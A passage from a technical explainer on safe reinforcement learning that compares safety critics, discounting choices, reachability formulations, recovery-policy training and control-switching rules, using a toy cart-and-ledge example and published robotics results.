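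A higher γ_risk also makes errors in the starting values take longer to disappear. A full pass through all states multiplies these errors by γ_risk, so a tenfold reduction takes about 10 passes at 0.8 and about 229 at 0.99. Chen and colleagues raise the same two objections to safety values learned one step at a time: information about a violation moves back only one step per update, and errors spread with it.

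### Doing without the discount

With γ_risk = 1, Q_risk is the probability of a violation regardless of when it occurs, so action A has a value of 1 and action B a value of 0.2. Thananjeyan and colleagues published no γ_risk setting above 0.85.

Without discounting (γ_risk = 1), the Bellman equation may not have a unique solution. Suppose a cart has stopped on the last cell and stays there. Its cost is 0 and its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation is Q_risk = 0 + 1·Q_risk. The correct value, 0, satisfies this, but so does 0.7. If the network starts with an estimate of 0.7, training on the parked cart will never correct it. With γ_risk = 0.9, the equation becomes Q_risk = 0.9·Q_risk, and the only solution is 0. Discounting makes the update a contraction, meaning that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so they converge to the same solution.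 Runs that always end after a limited time avoid the problem without a discount, because the value at the end is known.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, propose discounting only some of the steps. They study tasks such as "visit the goal again and again, forever", where the aim is to maximise the probability of success and speed is irrelevant. In their example, one action leads for certain to a goal state that the system then revisits every second step. The other leads with probability α to a goal state that it revisits on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With one point per visit and ordinary discounting, the totals are in the ratio

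1/(1 − γ²) to α/(1 − γ).

The risky action wins if α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). With α = 0.9, that is true for every γ above 0.11, so moving γ closer to 1 makes no difference. (The paper gives the condition as α > ½ for any γ, but by its own formula this holds only in the limit as γ approaches 1.)

Eventual discounting applies the factor γ only to steps spent in a goal state, so every successful run has the same total, 1/(1 − γ), however long it takes between visits. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's probability of success is within 2·ln(1/γ)·O of the best possible, where O is the largest number of goal visits that any policy can be expected to make on runs that eventually fail. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the gap is at most about ten percentage points.

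Goodall and Belardinelli use eventual discounting to train the recovery policy in RECREG, with violations in place of goals. Once the system enters an unsafe state, it can never leave, so it keeps incurring the cost. A safe run therefore has a total cost of 0, and an unsafe run has a total of 1/(1 − γ) whenever the violation occurs. Because a safe run never visits an unsafe state, O is 0, and there is no gap between the discounted objective and the probability of failure. With γ = 0.8, the values of A and B are 5 and 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives their true probabilities of failure, 1 and 0.2.

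The proof in the paper's appendix shows that minimising the discounted cost minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The phrase "maximizing the probability" in the sentence before Proposition 1 is therefore an error.

Eventual discounting corrects the ranking of the actions but doesn't solve the problem of the parked cart. The factor is still 1 in every safe state, so a wrong initial value there can persist. The proposition covers which policy is best, but not how quickly a learning algorithm finds it.

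### Counting violations within a fixed window

A third possibility is to give every violation within the next H steps a weight of 1 and ignore the rest. Goodall and Belardinelli use this weighting in the switch itself. They assume that some finite number of steps, H*, is enough to detect every unsafe action, meaning that if the risk over an unlimited future reaches the threshold, the risk over the next H* steps does too.

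The model-free version keeps a separate table of risks for each number of remaining steps. The one-step table records whether an action causes a violation immediately. The two-step table takes the greater of the immediate violation and the next state's one-step risk, then averages over the possible next states. Longer tables are built the same way up to H*, with the recovery policy choosing every action after the first. On the cart, the one-step table gives driving at d = 0 a risk of 1, the two-step table adds d = 1, and the four-step table adds d = 3. The switch then fires in time. Because each table depends only on a shorter one, no estimate depends on itself.

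The cut-off is abrupt, however. A three-step window gives driving at d = 3 a risk of 0, whereas discounting would give it some weight. In the example with actions A and B, a window of ten steps gives the correct values of 1 and 0.2, but a window of nine makes A look perfectly safe. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing H* until the system is as safe as required, or using knowledge of the environment to choose it. One of their requirements for the video game Seaquest is that a submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. With γ_risk = 0.8, a violation 30 steps away would have a weight of about 0.001.

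They say that increasing H* beyond the necessary minimum does not affect the guarantees and only takes more computation. This applies if the risks are exact. If the system has to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from data, their bound on the number of visits needed to each state-action pair grows with the square of H*, so doubling H* quadruples the bound.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a fixed-window critic for four-legged robots, for which a slight scuff of the foot may cause a fall only several steps later. They label each moment in recorded runs "unsafe" if the run terminates within the next H steps and "safe" otherwise, and the critic learns to predict the label. Because the labels come straight from the recordings, a fall affects all of the preceding H steps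 at once, instead of propagating back one update at a time. However, the labels describe the policy that produced the run, so this critic also estimates the risk of a particular policy.

A discount factor remains, but only to weight training examples. An unsafe example whose fall is n steps away has γ_label^n times the weight of a safe one, on the grounds that a label is less reliable when the fall is further off. This weighting lowers the predicted risk when failure is uncertain, but has no effect when failure is certain, because all the examples from that state have the same label. Suppose half of the runs from some state end in a fall ten steps later. With γ_label = 0.9, each unsafe example has a weight of 0.35, and the critic that best fits the weighted data predicts a 26% risk instead of 50%.

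Other parts of the method raise the estimate again. Ju and colleagues draw a fixed share of each training batch from a separate memory of unsafe examples, and they combine several critics in a way that favours the most pessimistic, so the estimate is better understood as a safety score than as a probability. In their tests, longer windows were better at preventing delayed failures but made the critic harder to train, and could make it overcautious in unfamiliar conditions. A fixed window removes the preference for late failures, but designers still have to choose the horizon.

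### The worst margin instead of the total cost

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, replaces the violation cost with a margin m, which is positive while the system is safe and negative once it breaks a constraint. The value of a state is the lowest margin the system will reach from there. A negative value means the system will break a constraint, and a positive value measures how close it will come to breaking one.

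*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which an adversarial disturbance pushes the system toward the forbidden region and the controller acts against it. The method therefore determines whether the disturbance can force a violation, whereas Q_risk estimates the probability of one. The method also needs a graded measure of danger, while Recovery RL needs only labels of 0 and 1.

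Let the cart's margin be d + 1 on the track and −1 over the ledge. Without discounting, the value satisfies

V(s) = min{m(s), V(s′)}.

This equation has the same weakness as Q_risk with γ_risk = 1. For a cart parked on the last cell, where m is 1, it becomes V = min{1, V}, which any number up to 1 satisfies. Akametalu and colleagues note that such calculations give the correct answer only from particular starting values, and introduce a discount to remove this restriction.

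Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues made the connection to reinforcement learning in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their discounted safety Bellman equation, as Chen and colleagues restate it but with the signs reversed so that positive means safe, is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·m(s) + γ·min{m(s), V(s′)}.

The episode ends with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the current margin counts. Otherwise, the value is the lower of the current margin and the value of the next state. These two cases define an equation with a unique solution, which standard reinforcement learning methods can approximate from data. But the solution mixes present and future margins, so a large margin now can outweigh a violation later.

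In every row of the table, the cart drives at full speed and falls, so the true value is always −1.

| Driving at | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| d = 1 | −0.08 | −0.52 | −0.95 |
| d = 2 | +0.54 | −0.17 | −0.91 |
| d = 3 | +1.23 | +0.25 | −0.86 |

With γ = 0.9, driving at d = 3 has a positive value and so counts as safe, although it makes failure unavoidable. With γ = 0.8, even the irrecoverable position at d = 2 counts as safe. Discounting has made the safe set too large. The value regains its original meaning only as γ approaches 1, so practitioners usually raise γ gradually during training.

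The earlier formula of Akametalu and colleagues has a similar effect. They subtract an upper bound L from every margin, discount the result and add L back at the end. If L is 5 and γ is 0.9, a violation with a margin of −1 has a value of 5 − 6 × 0.9 = −0.4 when it is one step away and 5 − 6 × 0.9² = +0.14 when it is two steps away. They present the method as a way to approximate the reachable set from above and below.

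### Two attempts at a repair

In the discounted safety equation, γ has to be below 1 for learning to settle on one answer, and close to 1 for that answer to be correct. Chen and colleagues use a separate parameter for each requirement. Their method, λ-Reachability, draws a random number of steps n for each training target, with probability λ of adding another step each time, so the average is 1/(1 − λ). It takes the worst margin recorded over those n steps and, with probability δ^n, also takes into account the critic's current estimate for the final state. Learning is stable for any δ below 1, and the value approaches the undiscounted one as λ approaches 1.

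If a recorded fall began with driving at d = 3, the sampled steps include the fall when n is at least five, which has probability λ⁴. With λ = 0.99, the paper's main setting, 96% of the training targets for that action include the actual violation. With λ = 0.5, only 6% do, and the rest can reflect it only through the critic's estimates.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot, in simulation and on hardware, with margins for balance and collisions. They report that it estimated the boundaries of the safe set and the margins more accurately than the one-step equation, whose γ they raised from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The evaluation assumes that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe, which they acknowledge can bias the labels. They also describe λ as a way to set the safety horizon, which γ set in the one-step equation. For any λ below 1, a violation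 much further away than 1/(1 − λ) steps will rarely appear in a training target.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead look for a discount that cannot change the sign of the value. They adopt a formula from Choi and colleagues, in which the value is the lowest of the discounted margins

m₀, γm₁, γ²m₂, …

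Discounting multiplies each margin by a positive number, which preserves its sign, so the value is negative exactly when a violation occurs. For the cart that drives at d = 3, with γ = 0.9, the discounted margins are 4, 2.7, 1.62, 0.73 and −0.66. The value is the lowest of these, −0.66, so the action correctly counts as unsafe. With γ = 0.5 the value would be −0.06, which is still negative. El-Hajj and colleagues show that this value is the unique solution of a Bellman equation and that repeated updates converge to it. They work out the theory for reaching a target and remark that avoiding one is analogous.

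Akametalu and colleagues had considered the same formula in 2018 and rejected it. Discounting should make later margins count for less, but it shrinks a positive margin towards zero, which makes it more likely to be the minimum. El-Hajj and colleagues can accept this because they need only the sign of the value. However, over an unlimited future, the discounted margins of a safe run shrink to zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0, whether the cart is parked one cell from the ledge or a hundred. If γ is 0.9, a violation 50 steps away with a margin of −1 has a value of −0.005, which a neural network with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish from 0. The version with a finite time limit keeps safe values above zero, but the value of a distant violation is just as close to zero. γ therefore limits how far ahead a network that learns the value can detect a violation, even though the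 exact solution has no such limit.

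## Training the recovery policy to minimise risk

Recovery RL trains the recovery policy to choose, in each state s, the action a with the lowest Q_risk(s,a). If two actions carry the same risk, this objective does not favour the one that preserves more of the task policy's progress.

The critic's estimates do not have to be right at first for this training to work. Suppose the untrained recovery policy is the coin-tossing one from the section on the safety critic, for which braking at d = 3 has a risk of 0.75 and driving a risk of 1. Braking has the lower risk, so training makes it more likely. Once the policy always brakes, the critic's estimate for braking falls to 0. The first critic greatly overestimated the risk of braking under a good policy, but it ranked the two actions correctly, which was all the training required.

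### When minimising the cost is enough

An expected discounted cost is an average over possible futures, so it is not obvious that the policy with the lowest average is also a safe one. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which it is. They train a backup policy on nothing but

V(x) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

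where x is the starting state and the cost c can be any non-negative number. They call a policy δ-safe if there is a set of safe states that it leaves with a probability of at most δ on each step. It then stays inside for K steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)^K. Their theorem states that the policy with the lowest expected cost is δ-safe for some δ below 1.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows a probability distribution over the ways the system might behave, though not which of them is true, and that training finds the actual minimum. It also needs three conditions on the cost:

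- Every unsafe state costs at least some fixed amount ĉ.
- Some policy can bring the cost down. Formally, its total cost satisfies V(x) ≤ θ₁·c(x) + θ₂, with θ₁ below 1/(1 − γ). A cost that never fell would add up to exactly c/(1 − γ).
- Unsafe states are expensive enough to stand out from the cost that even this policy cannot remove. In the simplest case, ĉ must exceed θ₂/(1 − θ₁(1 − γ)).

If γ = 0.9 and the policy halves the cost on every step, the discounted total is 1.82 times the current cost, θ₂ is 0, and any positive ĉ is sufficient. If disturbances also add 0.1 to the cost on each step, the cost settles at 0.2 instead of 0, θ₂ rises to 1.64, and ĉ must be above 2. An unsafe state must therefore cost more than ten times the level at which the cost settles.

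These conditions cannot all hold if there is an unsafe state that the system can never leave. If the cart lies at the foot of the drop and incurs a cost of 1 for ever, its total is 10 under every policy, and no choice of constants satisfies the last condition. The theorem therefore suits violations that a controller can end, such as speeding, better than it suits accidents. Thananjeyan and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a move to a harmless resting state, which removes this obstacle in theory, but they leave formal guarantees to future work.

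The conclusion is also weak, because the proof shows only that δ is below 1. A policy with δ = 0.5 may leave its safe set on every second step. The theorem does establish that a designer can get some degree of safety without building risk aversion into the training objective. Minimising an ordinary average is enough, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can do that.

Lederer and colleagues allow a cost of 0 or 1 in principle but advise against it, because the cost is the same everywhere until the violation and so gives the learning algorithm no slope. They prefer a graded cost. In their simulation, a two-legged running robot must keep its speed at or below 2, and the cost is the speed plus 10, where −10 is the lowest speed they consider. This cost rewards the backup policy for running backwards, as far below the limit as possible. Recovery RL keeps the 0/1 label and gets its slope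 from the critic, whose estimates rise as a violation approaches.

### Following the critic or planning ahead

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a neural network that maps a state directly to an action. Its training follows deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions such as motor forces. The critic estimates the risk of an action and the direction in which a small change to the action would lower that risk. Suppose the network outputs a braking force of 0.4, the critic estimates its risk at 0.60, and that estimate falls by 0.5 for each extra unit of force. A force of 0.5 should lower the estimate to about 0.55, so the update adjusts the weights to make the network brake slightly harder in this state.

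The network always gives the same action for a given state. The task policy uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour, but Thananjeyan and colleagues left the bonus out here because they did not want the recovery policy to explore widely. Before the task begins, they train the critic and recovery policy together for 10,000 steps on the offline data. With each batch, they update the critic and then move the policy towards the actions with the lowest risk according to the updated critic.

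A policy trained this way moves towards the actions with the lowest estimated risk, even when the estimate is too low. Suppose two actions each have a true risk of 0.3, but the critic rates them at 0.2 and 0.4. The policy learns to choose the first, which is no safer than the second, and its estimated risk is then lower than its true risk.

The model-based version has no policy network. It learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it plans with that model whenever it has control. For a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the states that would follow and adds up the critic's estimates along the way:

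Q_risk(s₀,a₀) + Q_risk(s₁,a₁) + … + Q_risk(s_H,a_H).

The planner executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest sum, then plans again from the new state. It is PETS, an existing algorithm that predicts outcomes with five neural networks to allow for errors in any one of them. PETS draws 400 candidate sequences, keeps the best 40, draws new ones similar to those, and repeats this for five rounds. The planning distance H is 5 steps in the first two navigation tasks and 15 in the block tasks. For camera images, a different model first compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers change.

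Both versions clearly beat the earlier methods in the navigation tasks. The model-based version also beat them in the two block tasks, but the model-free version did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

Suppose the critic assigns 0.10 to moving the gripper left and 0.20 to moving it right, and the learned model predicts two further steps in each direction.

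| First action | Now | Next step | Step after | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The model-free policy learns to go left, and the planner goes right. With γ_risk = 0.85, a risk of 0.10 now should mean a risk of about 0.12 on the next step, so the estimates for going left are inconsistent, and the first is probably wrong. The planner sums the estimates, so the later ones can outweigh the first. This works only if the model predicts the later states well and the critic is not wrong about all of them.

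The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the two versions differed in more than their training. On Object Extraction, the model-free version used γ_risk = 0.75 and ε_risk = 0.25, so an inevitable violation could trigger the switch up to four steps ahead. The model-based version used 0.85 and 0.35, which extended this to six steps. In the task with the moving obstacle, the limits were six steps for the model-free version and eight for the model-based one. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned each version separately, so neither had to run with settings chosen for the other, but the planner also had two more steps in which to act, which may explain some of its advantage.

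### Where the violations happened

Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the recovery policy was in control when a violation occurred. The figures already given for Object Extraction and the surgical robot are part of that count.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
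| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot with camera | 0% | not tested |

These percentages are shares of the violations, not violation rates. On Object Extraction, the planner had the fewest violations of any method compared, even though its share was 98%.

A high share can result from a poor recovery policy or from an alarm that came too late for any policy. With the Navigation 2 settings, for example, when the recovery policy takes over the cart at d = 2, it brakes perfectly but the cart still falls, and the fall is counted as a failure during recovery. More training would not help there; the remedy is a longer risk horizon. To tell a poor policy from a late alarm, one would have to start a near-perfect controller from the handover states and check whether it can still avoid the violation.

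On the surgical robot, the critic was at fault. It gave the last action before every collision a value of 0.05 or less, but with γ_risk = 0.55, the correct value for an action certain to cause a collision on the next step is 0.55. Improving the recovery policy could not have prevented these collisions, because it was not activated. The moving obstacle is an intermediate case, since nearly three quarters of the violations with the planner occurred without an active alarm.

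Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging. They argue that if recovery is hard to learn, the critic's alarm could be used to call a human supervisor instead. On Object Extraction, a supervisor would have been called before nearly every violation. The call might not have left enough time, however, because a supervisor also needs the alarm to come before the situation is irrecoverable, and people react more slowly than a control program.

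### Avoiding a violation and getting back

A recovery policy should return the system to a state where the task policy can carry on, but minimising risk does not require this. Once the cart has braked and stands on the last cell, its risk under continued braking is 0, and no action can lower it further. Each time the task policy proposes to drive, the switch rejects the proposal and the recovery policy brakes again, so the cart stays safe but never moves again.

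A recovery policy trained to minimise risk moves the system away from danger only while staying put carries some risk. For example, a drone hovering next to a wall in gusty wind can reduce its risk by moving away, so the policy will learn to do that. The planner's summed objective also gives some incentive to leave quickly, because each further step in a risky region adds to the total. Shithil and Liu get a similar effect by giving their recovery policy a reward of −Q_risk on every step. But none of these objectives favours moving from a state whose risk is already 0.

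An older approach rewards a policy for returning to the start. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise a task without a person resetting everything after each attempt. They train a forward policy to attempt the task and a reset policy to bring the robot back to its starting conditions, and the two take turns. The reset policy's reward is high in states typical of the start, such as standing upright for a walking robot.

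The reset policy's critic also serves as a safety check. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset(s,a) is the probability that the reset policy will succeed after action a in state s. When this value falls below a minimum, the system discards the action and starts the reset early. The method needs no labelled violations, since it treats an action as dangerous if the robot cannot undo it. A person steps in for a "hard reset" only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

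In a small grid world with traps, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without slowing learning. Lower minimums also led to more hard resets on two simulated robots, one that pushes a puck and one that runs near a cliff. Eysenbach and colleagues needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training for the puck and about a tenth as many for the runner. The puck task took somewhat longer to learn, but the runner earned a much higher final reward, because under ordinary training it spent much of its time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

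Reversibility is a strict standard, however. The cart has no reverse gear, so a reset policy could never return it to its starting cell, and the check would reject its first step. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that at least one of the best task outcomes is reversible. One of their grid worlds has two equally good goals, only one of which allows a return, and the reset policy keeps the agent away from the other. That is harmless when a reversible goal exists, but a robot that has to glue two parts together has no reversible way to finish its task. The standard is too lax in another respect, because a robot can bump into a person, drive back to its starting point and end in the same state it started in. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider a full reset impractical or inefficient in many cases, and describe their recovery policy as making an approximate reset to a nearby safe state.

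Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, replace the starting point with a destination chosen for its safety. Their base set is a small region around an equilibrium, such as steady driving in the middle of a lane, in which a simple controller provably keeps the system for as long as necessary. The backup policy only has to get there. Its objective, the safe-arrival value, is

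β^N if the system reaches the base set after N steps without a violation, and 0 otherwise,

where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. A policy that stops short of the base set gets 0, the same as one that crashes, so standing still at the edge of danger no longer pays.

Discounting favours delaying violations in Q_risk, but in the safe-arrival value it favours speed, because a later arrival counts for less. With β = 0.9, reaching the base set in five steps is worth 0.59 and reaching it in twelve is worth 0.28. When the system's behaviour is fully predictable, discounting cannot make a failure look better than a success, because every safe arrival has a positive value and everything else has a value of 0. Yun and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective takes the fastest safe route.

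Yun and colleagues want the backup policy to reach the base set quickly because their safety check simulates it for a limited time and lets the task policy act only if the simulated run gets there in time. A faster backup policy passes this check from more states, which gives the task policy more freedom. They compared the learned backup policy with a hand-designed one, keeping the rest of the system the same. In a lane-keeping task, the learned policy succeeded from 33% of tested states and the hand-designed one from 23%. For a simulated quadrotor under a ceiling, the success rates were 84% and 60%, and close to the ceiling they were 69% and 36%. The learned policy also reduced the average tracking error in the lane-keeping task from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. The comparison shows that a learned backup policy can beat a conventional controller, but it does not show that safe arrival is a better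 training objective than violation costs, because Yun and colleagues did not train a backup policy on violation costs.

The approach requires exact equations of motion and a base set in which a controller has been proven able to hold the system. In random systems, its values also no longer cleanly separate success from failure. For example, if a fast route takes five steps and succeeds 60% of the time, while a slow one takes twelve steps and always succeeds, their values with β = 0.9 are 0.35 and 0.28, so the policy chooses the fast route. Yun and colleagues note that the definition extends to random systems, but designers would have to choose β as carefully as γ_risk there. When the system cannot reach the base set, the objective assigns the same value to a harmless stop and a crash, whereas a recovery policy trained on Q_risk would still choose the stop.

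### Learning recovery from demonstrations

A recovery policy has to act well in states close to failure, but a robot can practise there only by risking failure. Li and colleagues therefore train their recovery policy entirely from recordings, before the robot starts to improve at its task. Failure-Aware RL, their method, uses three sets of recordings: successful attempts at the task, failures, and recoveries, which show how to avoid a failure or escape from a state close to one. In simulation, a script supplied 120 recoveries per task. For the real robot arm, a person steered it by remote control, which took 10 to 20 minutes per set for each task.

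Training begins with behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This needs no reward or risk estimate, but the resulting policy can be only about as good as the demonstrator, and it has no guidance in states that the recordings don't cover. The second stage is offline fine-tuning with Uni-O4, an earlier algorithm by Lei and colleagues, which makes actions with better-than-average results more likely but limits each change. If the limit is 20% and the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, raising that figure above 12% does not improve the objective any further. The limit matters offline because the robot cannot try a new action to see whether it is a mistake. Li and colleagues say that this stage mirrors the training of the task policy and do not define a separate reward for recovery. Much of the policy's safety therefore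 comes from the demonstrations, whereas in Recovery RL it comes from minimising Q_risk.

The risk estimate comes from a world model, a set of neural networks that predict what will happen next. One network compresses the state into a short code, a second predicts the next code from the current code and an action, and a third predicts whether the step violates a constraint. To assess a proposed action, the model predicts its result, asks the task policy what it would do there, and continues in this way for H steps. The estimate is the sum

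C₀ + γ_risk·C₁ + … + γ_risk^H·C_H,

where C_i is the predicted violation cost at step i. If γ_risk is 0.9 and the predictions are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. The recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues found that looking a short distance ahead was enough for the tasks they studied.

The model also learns to predict rewards and values, which are not used in the risk estimate. Li and colleagues include them to keep the network from overfitting to the few patterns that precede recorded violations. So that the simulated failures would resemble later ones, they ran the pretrained task policy with added noise and kept the failed runs, which totalled 20,000 to 200,000 steps.

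They tested the world model and the recovery policy by replacing one at a time. One variant used Recovery RL's critic in place of the world model. The other replaced the recovery policy with a planner that used the world model to search for a safe sequence of actions. The table gives the number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of training, averaged over three runs.

| Simulated task | Full method | Recovery RL's critic | Planner instead of recovery policy |
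|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both replacements increased failures on every task and roughly doubled them on the ball task. On the vase task, the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 700 episodes for both the full method and the planner.

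Differences in the planners and learned policies may explain why the last column seems to contradict Recovery RL, where planning beat a learned policy. Recovery RL's planner looks for the sequence with the lowest risk. The planner in this test discards sequences above a risk threshold and then picks the remaining one with the highest task reward, so it may stay as close to danger as the threshold allows. Recovery RL's learned policy had only the critic to learn from, while the one in this test had demonstrations of successful recoveries. Li and colleagues credit the demonstrations, which contain manoeuvres that a planner would have difficulty finding. Neither experiment compares a risk-minimising planner with a policy trained on demonstrations.

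### Freezing the recovery policy

Recovery RL continues to update the recovery policy when the robot starts to practise its task. In Failure-Aware RL, Li and colleagues instead freeze both the recovery policy and the world model and update only the task policy. They do this because a robot with a working safety mechanism rarely comes near a failure, and training a network on so few cases may make it worse. They report that freezing made exploration on the real robot safer, but give no figures for a version that kept learning. Shithil and Liu, who also freeze their recovery policy, add that practice near the point of failure can itself cause damage. A fixed recovery policy also helps the task policy, which would otherwise have to learn while the consequences of its rejected actions kept changing.

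The drawback is that the recovery policy cannot learn from its own failures. If it mishandles a certain situation, it will do so every time. It may also meet situations that its demonstrators never recorded, because the task policy changes during training. For example, a robot that learns to kick the ball harder will reach the edge of the field at speeds that did not occur in the recordings. The frozen world model can partly adapt to this change because it uses the current task policy at each predicted step. The recovery policy does not use the current task policy, so it may receive the alarm in time and still respond with a movement that suited a slower ball.

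Freezing the recovery policy instead of updating it online evidently did Recovery RL little harm on Object Extraction. But that task has one main kind of accident, which suits a frozen policy.

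## Handing over control, and what the task policy learns from it

Switching between the two policies also affects the task policy's training, because after a handover the robot carries out an action the task policy did not propose.

### The switching rule

In Thananjeyan and colleagues' version, the task policy proposes an action at each step and the safety critic scores it. The robot then executes either that action or the recovery policy's action, a_rec. The system stores the outcome and uses it to train both policies and the critic.

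The rule is applied afresh at each step, so the recovery policy keeps control only while the task policy's proposals remain too risky. On the cart, with an accurate critic and γ_risk = 1, the recovery policy starts braking at d = 3. One step later, the cart is at d = 2 with one braking step done. If the task policy proposes to drive, which would release the brake and make the fall certain, the recovery policy brakes again. If the task policy proposes to brake, its action is executed and it continues the stop itself.

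The critic scores only the task policy's proposal at each step, never the recovery policy's action, a_rec. In an irrecoverable state, the recovery policy acts even though the risk of its action is also above the threshold. Suppose that at d = 3 the task policy proposes driving on 70% of approaches and braking on 30%. The cart then brakes on every approach, 30% of the time because the task policy proposed it and 70% because the recovery policy took over.

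The score depends on both the state and the action, so the system can intervene one step earlier than it could by checking the state alone. A rule that checks only whether the current state is safe would let the cart drive at d = 3 and react at d = 2, when braking no longer helps. The score for driving at d = 3 takes the next state into account. Goodall and Belardinelli define safe sets for both states and state-action pairs, and RECREG's switch also uses the pairs.

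A rule based only on states has to hand over control with a safety margin. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for simulated walking robots. The recovery policy takes over when the robot's height and tilt differ too much from an upright pose, and it keeps control until the robot is back inside the permitted region. The designer sets this region by hand and widens it during training, so the switch needs no learned critic. But the rule overrides good actions as well as bad ones. For example, if a robot is too close to a wall, a state-based rule takes control whether the task policy is about to turn towards the wall or away from it, while a rule that scores each action can block only the turn towards the wall.

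### Comparing the action with the alternative

An absolute threshold does not depend on how well the recovery policy would do. For example, a robot on icy ground might face a risk of 0.25 from the proposed action and 0.30 from the recovery policy's action. If ε_risk is 0.2, the rule replaces the safer action with the riskier one.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the two options instead. Let μ be the backup policy, which has the role of the recovery policy. Q_μ(s,a) is the expected discounted violation cost if the robot takes action a and μ acts from then on, and V_μ(s) is the cost if μ acts immediately. The difference,

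A_μ(s,a) = Q_μ(s,a) − V_μ(s),

is called the advantage. Here it measures the extra risk of letting the task policy act for one more step. The robot executes the proposed action if the advantage is at most a small threshold, η, and otherwise the backup policy acts.

| Risk after the proposed action | Risk if the backup acts now | Absolute threshold of 0.2 | Advantage threshold of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
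| 0.01 | 0.00 | execute | execute |
| 0.10 | 0.00 | execute | replace |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | replace | execute |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | replace | replace |

The advantage rule is stricter where the backup policy is very safe and more lenient where it is not. Wagener and colleagues argue that absolute thresholds, including Recovery RL's, can be too conservative where the backup policy can no longer prevent a violation. At d = 2 and full speed, the cart falls after three steps whether it drives or brakes, so the advantage of driving is 0 and the task policy keeps control. A real cart should probably brake anyway, since a slower fall does less damage, but a violation cost of 0 or 1 does not account for the speed of the fall.

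The advantage rule also limits the risk of a whole run. Suppose that the backup policy would have a 2% chance of a violation if it controlled the robot from the start. Each action of the task policy changes this figure, on average, by the action's advantage. With η = 0, no permitted action raises it, so the total risk stays at or below 2% however long the run is. With a larger η, each step can add up to η, and discounting shrinks the later additions:

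risk of the run ≤ V_μ(start) + η·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = V_μ(start) + η/(1 − γ).

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, a standard result that expresses the difference between two policies' values as a discounted sum of advantages. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds at most 0.1 to the risk, but a threshold of 0.01 can add as much as 1, at which point the bound guarantees nothing.

An absolute threshold on the backup policy's risk gives no such limit, because the task policy can take a fresh risk just below the threshold on every step. Setting that threshold to zero would stop the accumulation, but it would also reject every action in states where the backup policy has any risk. An advantage threshold of zero still allows at least one action in every state, because the action with the lowest Q_μ is no riskier than the backup policy.

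The bound requires a backup policy that is safe from the start of a run, but the policy need not be safe from every state. The bound also depends on how accurate the risk estimates are. Wagener and colleagues allow the estimate for an action to be up to σ less than its immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This adds σ/(1 − γ) to the bound, so an error of 0.001 weakens the guarantee as much as a threshold of 0.001.

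### An altered environment

Once the switch is in place, some of the task policy's actions no longer have their ordinary effects. Proposing to drive at d = 3 makes the cart brake. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe this as a new MDP for the task policy, with the transition probabilities

P′(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a) if Q_risk(s,a) ≤ ε_risk,
P′(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,a_rec) otherwise.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the task policy in this altered environment if the training data describe the environment correctly, which relabelling ensures.

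Suppose the track has a side branch at d = 3 that leads to a station, and turning off there earns two points. Driving straight on would earn four points before the fall. The task policy has its own critic, the task critic, which currently estimates a reward of 4 for driving straight on and 2 for taking the branch. The task policy proposes to drive on, the safety critic rejects this, and the recovery policy brakes. The cart stops on the last cell and earns nothing.

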